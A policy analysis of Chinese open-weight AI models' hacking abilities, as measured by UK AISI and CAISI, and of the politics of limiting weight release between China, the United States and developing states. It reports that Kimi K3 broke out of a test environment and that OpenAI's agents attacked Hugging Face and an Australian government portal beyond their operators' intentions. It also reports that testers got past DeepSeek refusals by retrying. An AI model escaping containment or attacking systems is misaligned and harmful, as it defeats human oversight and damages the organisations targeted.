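AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as attacking websites and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier. Only eight tasks were at expert level, so the average reflects ordinary hacking skills more than elite ones, though GLM-5.2 kept pace at every difficulty level.

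AISI then told the models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the best at cyberattacks, so "four to seven months" seems to fit GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek. AISI regards this test as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it uses fewer scenarios, and the network has no defenders.

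The models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out later in July, is stronger. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, measuring how far each model got towards a working attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

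These results are less reassuring than they look because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but they did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal with an ordinary account would face safeguards on the American model but, in effect, none on Kimi K3, and may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful despite its lower score.

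It is hard to say how long the gap will last. AISI's July comparison matched the Chinese models with closed ones released up to February 2026, before two American models made unusually large jumps in April. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across all the abilities it measured. If the four-to-seven-month gap held, an open-weight model with the cyber skills of OpenAI's Astra would appear between January and April 2027.

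Hackers have already used a model from China's DeepSeek in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike, which Ding and Anderson cite. This shows misuse, but it does not show how much the model added to what the hackers could already do. Ding and Anderson also report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, though it did not go on to attack other companies' websites.

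The CAICT tests that produced attack code from Chinese open-source models support the same conclusion. The evidence on biology is much thinner. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, which found no model past a red line, are now well over a year old, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its cyber results. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber ability, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a point where they could do real harm.

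### What Chinese officials say about release

Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. He disagrees with observers who took the speech as a decision to keep releasing weights whatever the risks, because Xi also called for security and control in it, and because the phrase about open source comes from a 2017 plan that predates today's language models. The chair's statement from the conference, which Jiemian published, also qualifies its support for open source. It encourages open-source ecosystems "in a responsible manner" and respects "the independent choices of enterprises", which leaves a company free to publish its weights or keep them private.

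TC260's Framework 2.0 treats open source as something to manage. According to Geopolitechs, the developments that led to it include small open-source models, which make it easier for newcomers to use AI. Geopolitechs also lists open-source and supply-chain security among the framework's measures. Supply-chain security usually means stopping a flaw in a popular component from spreading to everything built on it. This is a different problem from a model that works properly and helps a criminal who asks. The framework's advice to keep sensitive weapons data out of training comes closer to addressing the catastrophic danger.

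The commerce and science ministries went further on 16 October 2026, when they proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

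According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no Chinese model is thought to meet the first condition, and four, including Kimi K3, meet the second. These conditions are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both did well in AISI's hacking tests, but neither reaches 2 trillion parameters. A model could also, in principle, need a licence because it was unusually safe.

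The draft also restricts open release only lightly. In answers to journalists reprinted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, the ministry promises automatic licences for companies that publish their technology and exempts anything already public. In the same article, a social media account run by the state broadcaster says that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then went ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. Registration is the only part of the AI package in force. Consultation on the rest ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called it a proposal on 3 December.

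One item comes much closer to a catastrophic limit. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ministries want to prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The automatic licences cover only restricted technologies, so companies could not use them to export prohibited ones. It is unclear whether the prohibition would cover a general-purpose model that is very good at writing attack code. If so, China would have a red line on release, but only for exports. The exemption for public technology could also give companies a reason to publish before the rule takes effect.

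### What Chinese companies are doing

Companies have already become more careful. Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and told organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson link the recent cuts to the proposed export ban.

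Safety may not be the only reason a company keeps its weights, since doing so lets it charge for every use of the model, and Alibaba has a cloud business to sell it through. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which few customers could run themselves. Removing attack skills from a model before release is better evidence of concern about misuse, since it makes the product slightly worse. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, says that leaving material about attacks out of training balances cost and effectiveness well, but not perfectly.

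### When would a state accept a limit?

Under a simple rule, a developing state backs a limit on release if the harm it expects to avoid outweighs the benefit it gives up. All figures below are invented.

Suppose the limit cuts by one percentage point the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that would cost the country $10 billion. That cut is worth 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. If open models bring the country $200 million a year and the limit takes all of that away, the country should refuse. But if the developer still offers the same models as a hosted service, and this keeps three-quarters of the value, the limit costs only $50 million a year and the country should accept.

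With these figures, the limit is worthwhile only if hosted access keeps more than half of the value. The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Invented case | Harm avoided per year | Value given up per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute for open models | $100 million | $200 million | Refuse |
| Hosted access keeps 75% of the value | $100 million | $50 million | Accept |
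| Same access, but the limit cuts the risk by only 0.3 points | $30 million | $50 million | Refuse |
| No hosted access, but older open models keep 80% of the value | $100 million | $40 million | Accept |

The last case may be the most realistic, because a limit on release wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded. A government would lose only the difference between the newest model and the best one it already has. But that difference would grow each year as hosted models improved.

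The rule leaves out several things. Nobody can currently measure a one-point change in the chance of a catastrophe, and a government without its own testers would have to rely on someone else's estimate. A state would also get most of the protection whether or not it backed the limit, so it might hold out for a better offer even when the rule favoured accepting. And the protection would shrink if developers outside the agreement kept publishing similar models.

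The rule also treats a $10 billion loss as a thousand times worse than a $10 million loss. For a country whose economy produces $40 billion a year, it would be far worse than that, and the government might sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, as people do when they insure a house. Deaths are even harder to include in the calculation, as is harm to other countries, which a purely selfish government would ignore. If a gang in one country used an open model to shut down hospitals in another, the first country's calculation would show no loss.

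The supplier or its government could also cut off hosted access. If the chance of the country losing access for any given year were one in five, the hosted service would keep 60% of the value on average instead of 75%. The state would still accept, but only narrowly, and it should refuse if the chance rose above one in three. A great power that uses access as leverage makes it less dependable, which makes strict limits harder to agree on.

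### Does open release make people safer?

Supporters of open release deny that a limit would reduce harm. They argue that attackers will get powerful tools anyway, through their own models or stolen accounts, and that open models give defenders the same tools. A bank in Nairobi that cannot get the restricted version of Astra could use Kimi K3 to look for flaws in its own systems. It would not have to send details of those flaws to a company abroad, and no supplier could withdraw the model halfway through the work. AISI worries about open release but accepts that it brings these benefits and that some safety research needs open weights.

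The argument from independence is about power as well as defence. If every country rents its AI from a few companies, those companies and their governments can raise the price, change the model or switch it off. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* makes this point about China's draft controls, which require a licence for weights but not for hosted access. Weights would give users control, while hosted access keeps foreign users dependent on a Chinese provider. On this view, a limit on weights could protect the supplier's leverage while looking like a safety measure.

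The main reply is that release can't be undone. A developer that finds criminals using its hosted model can block them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it loses these options once the weights are public. Defenders who find a flaw also have to repair it on every machine, which takes staff that many hospitals and ministries in poor countries don't have, while an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired machine.

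Attackers and defenders may be fairly evenly matched in cybersecurity, because the same model can find a flaw for either. In biology, attackers seem to have much more of an advantage. Even if a model helped design both a pathogen and its vaccine, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine while the disease spread. The case for releasing weights freely is therefore strong for models below any catastrophic threshold, plausible for models with moderate cyber skills, and weak for a model that could guide a novice to a dangerous pathogen.

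One compromise for cyber tools is to give defenders the model first and publish it later, if at all. The scientists asked for this kind of early access in their London statement, and Z.ai took a small step in that direction by issuing warnings before it published GLM-5.3. The four-to-seven-month gap that AISI measured already gives defenders some time, but only if they can use the best closed models. To benefit from the compromise, a bank in Nairobi would have to be among the defenders given early access.

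### Who would object?

China has reasons to oppose a release limit, and the states it supplies might be expected to join it. Webster thinks open models have brought China goodwill and attention, and a way to challenge the high prices of American companies. Chinese developers also lack the chips to serve many foreign users while training their next models, and open release lets other people supply the computing power. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* discusses a new American rule on chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule may make hosted access harder to provide.

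But China's interest in open release could fade as its models approach the frontier. The government would have more to fear from attacks that use them, and its companies could earn more by keeping the weights private. China could then support a stricter limit than its partners want. The South Centre has asked for open-source AI and compulsory technology sharing. If China offered hosted access instead, it would be refusing part of what developing states asked for.

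China could soften the refusal by making exceptions. The Commerce Ministry has promised WAICO members extra help with technology exports for capacity-building. If that help came to include powerful weights that other countries couldn't get, governments would have a strong reason to join WAICO. But the exception would also loosen the limit for several dozen governments, and it would be more valuable for more dangerous models.

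Developing states would probably disagree among themselves as well. India and Brazil have the engineers to adapt a large model and could find the hardware to run it, so they would lose a lot if they could only rent access to one. A small country that already rents would lose much less, and it might accept a limit in return for a cheap, dependable service and help with its defences.

A regional data centre that held the weights under inspection and served several countries might satisfy both groups, as long as no single supplier could switch it off. China's draft rules would make this harder, because a Chinese provider could get an automatic licence to run a restricted model on its own machines abroad but would normally need an ordinary licence to deploy it on its customers' machines.

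## How does rivalry between the United States and China affect what states will accept?

A state that can't get AI from China on acceptable terms may be able to get it from the United States, so the safety limits it will accept depend partly on what Washington offers and refuses. The Trump administration is keen to sell American AI abroad and opposes nearly any global rule on AI.

### What Washington offers

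At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the American delegation said the United States rejects global governance of AI, although it endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international talks must not "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

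This position rules out a binding catastrophic threshold set by the UN, but leaves room for one that the United States adopts for itself or agrees with China alone. But the administration also prefers voluntary measures at home. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any compulsory licensing.

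Washington wants other countries to use the American "AI stack" of chips, data centres and models. Basu reports that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, made this pitch in New Delhi. Basu also describes cuts to the State Department's cyber diplomacy and an American withdrawal from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cyber skills. China therefore has less competition in training officials than in selling them technology.

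The main American grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is not binding. At its second summit, in June 2026, the United States and 34 other nations signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours a "pro-growth" approach. Ten new partners joined Pax Silica itself, bringing the total to 24.

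Its funding is modest so far. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department expects to make three agreements of $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total, for a platform to speed up and track shipments of chips and minerals. The first trial is in Panama's ports. The platform would do little to help a government test a dangerous model.

### Kazakhstan signs everything

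Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July. In between, it joined the AI for Good Global Commission alongside American technology executives. In September it supported the Finnish president's declaration on independent testing.

None of these steps conflicts with the others, because none obliges Kazakhstan to do much. For example, it isn't known to have ratified the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan also has something to offer both sides, since it shares a long border with China and has large mineral deposits that American industry wants.

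Kazakhstan, however, is the only one of the ten new Pax Silica partners known to have signed the WAICO agreement. The other nine include Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, which have so far stayed out of China's organization. Some governments avoid choosing sides in less formal ways. Brazil and Kenya took part in the G7's discussions in France in June and signed with China in July. El Salvador joined Pax Silica shortly before its ambassador co-chaired the UN Global Dialogue.

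Having two suppliers makes it harder for either to impose a safety condition. Suppose China would provide a powerful model only to countries that let inspectors check how their ministries use it. Kazakhstan could ask Washington for a similar model without inspectors, and China would know this before making the demand. Having another supplier also makes it easier for Kazakhstan to refuse if one presses it to oppose a limit. A member of both groups could propose that they accept the same test results, though Kazakhstan doesn't appear to have done so.

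Washington may make this balancing harder. On 16 November it announced that exporters would need licences to ship certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are WAICO founders. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms renting the chips. It also covers Singapore and Thailand, which have not joined WAICO, so it is not a punishment for membership. But a Malaysian data-centre company may now have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't need. Malaysia's government will probably trust the next American proposal for AI security less as a result.

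### Is a safety limit a way to stay ahead?

China's phrase for this suspicion is "overstretching the national security concept". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, again warned against it and against technological barriers at the Security Council in late November, according to the news site El Balad. The principle sounds reasonable but includes no test for how much security is too much, so China could use it against an American chip control or against a threshold for models that help people make pathogens.

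Pakistan, another WAICO founder, made a similar argument in September. Its foreign minister called for human control of AI but said safety must not be a pretext for denying countries technology. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reads this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones. She adds that a few rich companies could most easily afford the extensive testing OpenAI and Anthropic propose.

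Trump suspects the opposite, that a limit would help those behind the United States catch up. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Either suspicion can be correct, depending on how the limit works. Suppose, using invented figures, that the best American model scores 80 on some measure of dangerous capability, the best Chinese model scores 65, and governments set a threshold of 70.

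| Design of the limit | What the leader must do | What happens to the gap of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to every model, including existing ones | Withdraw its best model | Can close completely |
| Exempts models that already exist | Stop at 80 | Can shrink only to 10 |
| Restricts chips for one country | Nothing | Probably grows |

The first design burdens the leader most, so it's hard to call it a trick for staying ahead. The second resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep the nuclear weapons they had. The third depends on who owns the model rather than what the model can do, so it isn't a catastrophic threshold. Pakistan's objection is strong against the second and third designs but weak against the first. Unfortunately, developing states have seen the third most, and the leader has the least reason to propose the first.

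### How rivalry loosens limits, and how it could tighten them

Trump's refusal to slow AI development is the clearest recent case of rivalry working against a limit. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a related argument in November, that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese AI. If a rival's dangerous models are a reason to move faster, evidence of danger will weaken the case for a limit. The rivalry may be partly an excuse, since this administration dislikes regulation in general, but it gives American officials an argument against limits that also appeals to people who take the risks seriously.

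The loosening is milder among developing states. Pakistan did not oppose a particular threshold, but its support for safety came with a condition about access. A government that wrote the same condition into a treaty could later use it to resist an inspection or a restriction on release.

The best example of the opposite effect came at the Security Council on 23 September. Kratsios opposed new global structures, while Fu asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Fu also said technology giants should accept legal regulation and public oversight. The following morning, Trump claimed China shared his wish to leave AI policy as it was. Hours later, Xi stood beside Trump at the White House and called for AI to remain under human control. Roytburg thinks this lets Beijing present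 itself as the responsible party.

China had already benefited from an American absence a year earlier. Trump left South Korea before the 2025 leaders' meeting of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, and Xi used the meeting to promote WAICO. According to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, Xi said the organization could set governance rules, a more ambitious role than the coordinating one its members later gave it.

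In these cases, China gained standing by supporting safeguards that don't include a threshold. Fu named no capability that developers must avoid and no inspector. Xinhua reports that he used the same speech to encourage open source and condemn exclusive technology groups. China needs to be only slightly stricter than Washington to look more responsible, and Washington's current standard is very low. If the United States backed mandatory testing, China would have to offer something more specific to keep its advantage with governments that want such testing. Rivalry would therefore probably tighten limits more if American policy were stricter to begin with.

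### The incident channel and the AI dialogue

While the two governments argued at the UN, they had begun to talk privately. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. China's Commerce Ministry called this round of talks the first dialogue on AI and placed it under the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

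On 25 September, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese call it the "AI Dialogue". Both texts mention risks and benefits but not thresholds.

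Neither government defined what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end of the channel. The article also cites a researcher, Christopher LaRoche, on why the channel could matter. He writes that if American AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, it's unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that it wasn't a deliberate attack.

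A channel of this kind is used after something has gone wrong, whereas a threshold is supposed to stop a developer beforehand. The channel might still help the two governments set a threshold later, because they have to agree on what counts as an incident before they can report incidents consistently. Their list might include an agent that escapes from a test environment or copies itself to an outside server, both of which are close to the red lines that scientists drew in Beijing.

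On 10 November Bessent said that in the next talks he wanted to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, discuss keeping human judgement in command, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit. In the Chinese account, Xi asked for more coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated his call for human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Americans described more specific results. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that AI should never take major military action without a human involved. Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would establish "joint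 guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing.

The military understanding resembles a red line because it prohibits something outright, but it is otherwise very loose. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two governments have yet to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute might satisfy the understanding.

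Neither government is known to have discussed a catastrophic threshold for civilian models. Comparing test methods would be a useful first step, because two governments can't agree on a limit if their tests produce different results for the same model. But each may be reluctant to show the other what its best models can do. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

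Placing the dialogue within trade talks gives AI the attention of senior officials who meet often, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 and that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

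### Would a deal between the two reach everyone else?

The United States and China could at first limit AI training almost on their own. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. A deal between them could protect developing states without giving those states any say in where the limit is set.

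Other countries would matter more if a deal between the United States and China covered the release or use of models, because their authorities would have to enforce the limits. The two powers might then follow the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, and states without nuclear weapons won changes, including stronger language on peaceful nuclear energy and a duty to negotiate disarmament. The superpowers decided the core of the treaty, but they needed other countries to join and had to offer something in return.

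China could present an agreed limit to WAICO as a recommendation, or to the Group of Friends it chairs with Zambia. Doing so would make China look like the country that brought the deal to the developing world, which gives China a clear motive to do it and the United States an equally clear motive to object. The United States belongs to no body that China leads on AI, and it rejects the UN as a place for AI rules. The G20 may be easier for both countries, because they are members alongside Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union, but most small states would still be left out of the talks. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, has promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

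An incident channel between two countries is also a poor substitute for a global one. OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government data portal, among other sites, and Australia is not part of the new arrangement. If an agent broke into a hospital network in Dhaka, neither power would be committed to telling Bangladesh. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a wider system to the Security Council. It would start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which he thinks every country could accept, then add ways for governments to check each other, and finally a global alert system. Developing states would gain a lot from the alert system, which wouldn't require them to give up any model.

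### Did the summer's incidents change anyone's mind?

The attack on Hugging Face in July gave governments a concrete example of agents acting beyond their operators' intentions. Chinese officials became more specific about such dangers in September. It is less clear that their policy changed, because Xi had already spoken of losing control of AI on 17 July, three days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible for the attack. When Fu spoke to the Security Council in October, he mentioned the risk of losing control of autonomous systems, but the subject was shipping, so he may have meant unmanned vessels.

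The incidents probably helped produce the US-China channel. An American government that had just rejected global oversight proposed it, and China accepted within about two months of the attack. Trump then went from saying in September that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail to promising joint guardrails in November. KJZZ links the November promise to political pressure over growing technology outages in the United States. Trump still told the APEC summit that he opposed "globalist regulation", which suggests that he has become more willing to deal with Beijing but no more willing to accept rules from the UN.

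The same attack also gave supporters of open models one of their best arguments. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team then used an open-source Chinese model. A cybersecurity official in a developing state could reasonably conclude that a limit on releasing model weights would make their ministry harder to defend, even though the attackers were also AI agents.

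Developing states' positions seem to have changed very little. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan supported the Finnish declaration two months after the attack, but there is no evidence that the attack persuaded them, and Kenya was already involved in international AI safety work. Pakistan raised the issues of cyberattacks and misinformation in September and backed China's initiative for AI cooperation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

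In November Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the Security Council that no state should ever use AI to target nuclear command systems, according to the Turkish site Haberler's *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. This is an unusually specific red line for a WAICO founder. However, Pakistan has nuclear weapons to protect, and the red line would fall outside WAICO's civilian remit. In the same speech, Shah repeated that security measures must not block other countries' access to technology.
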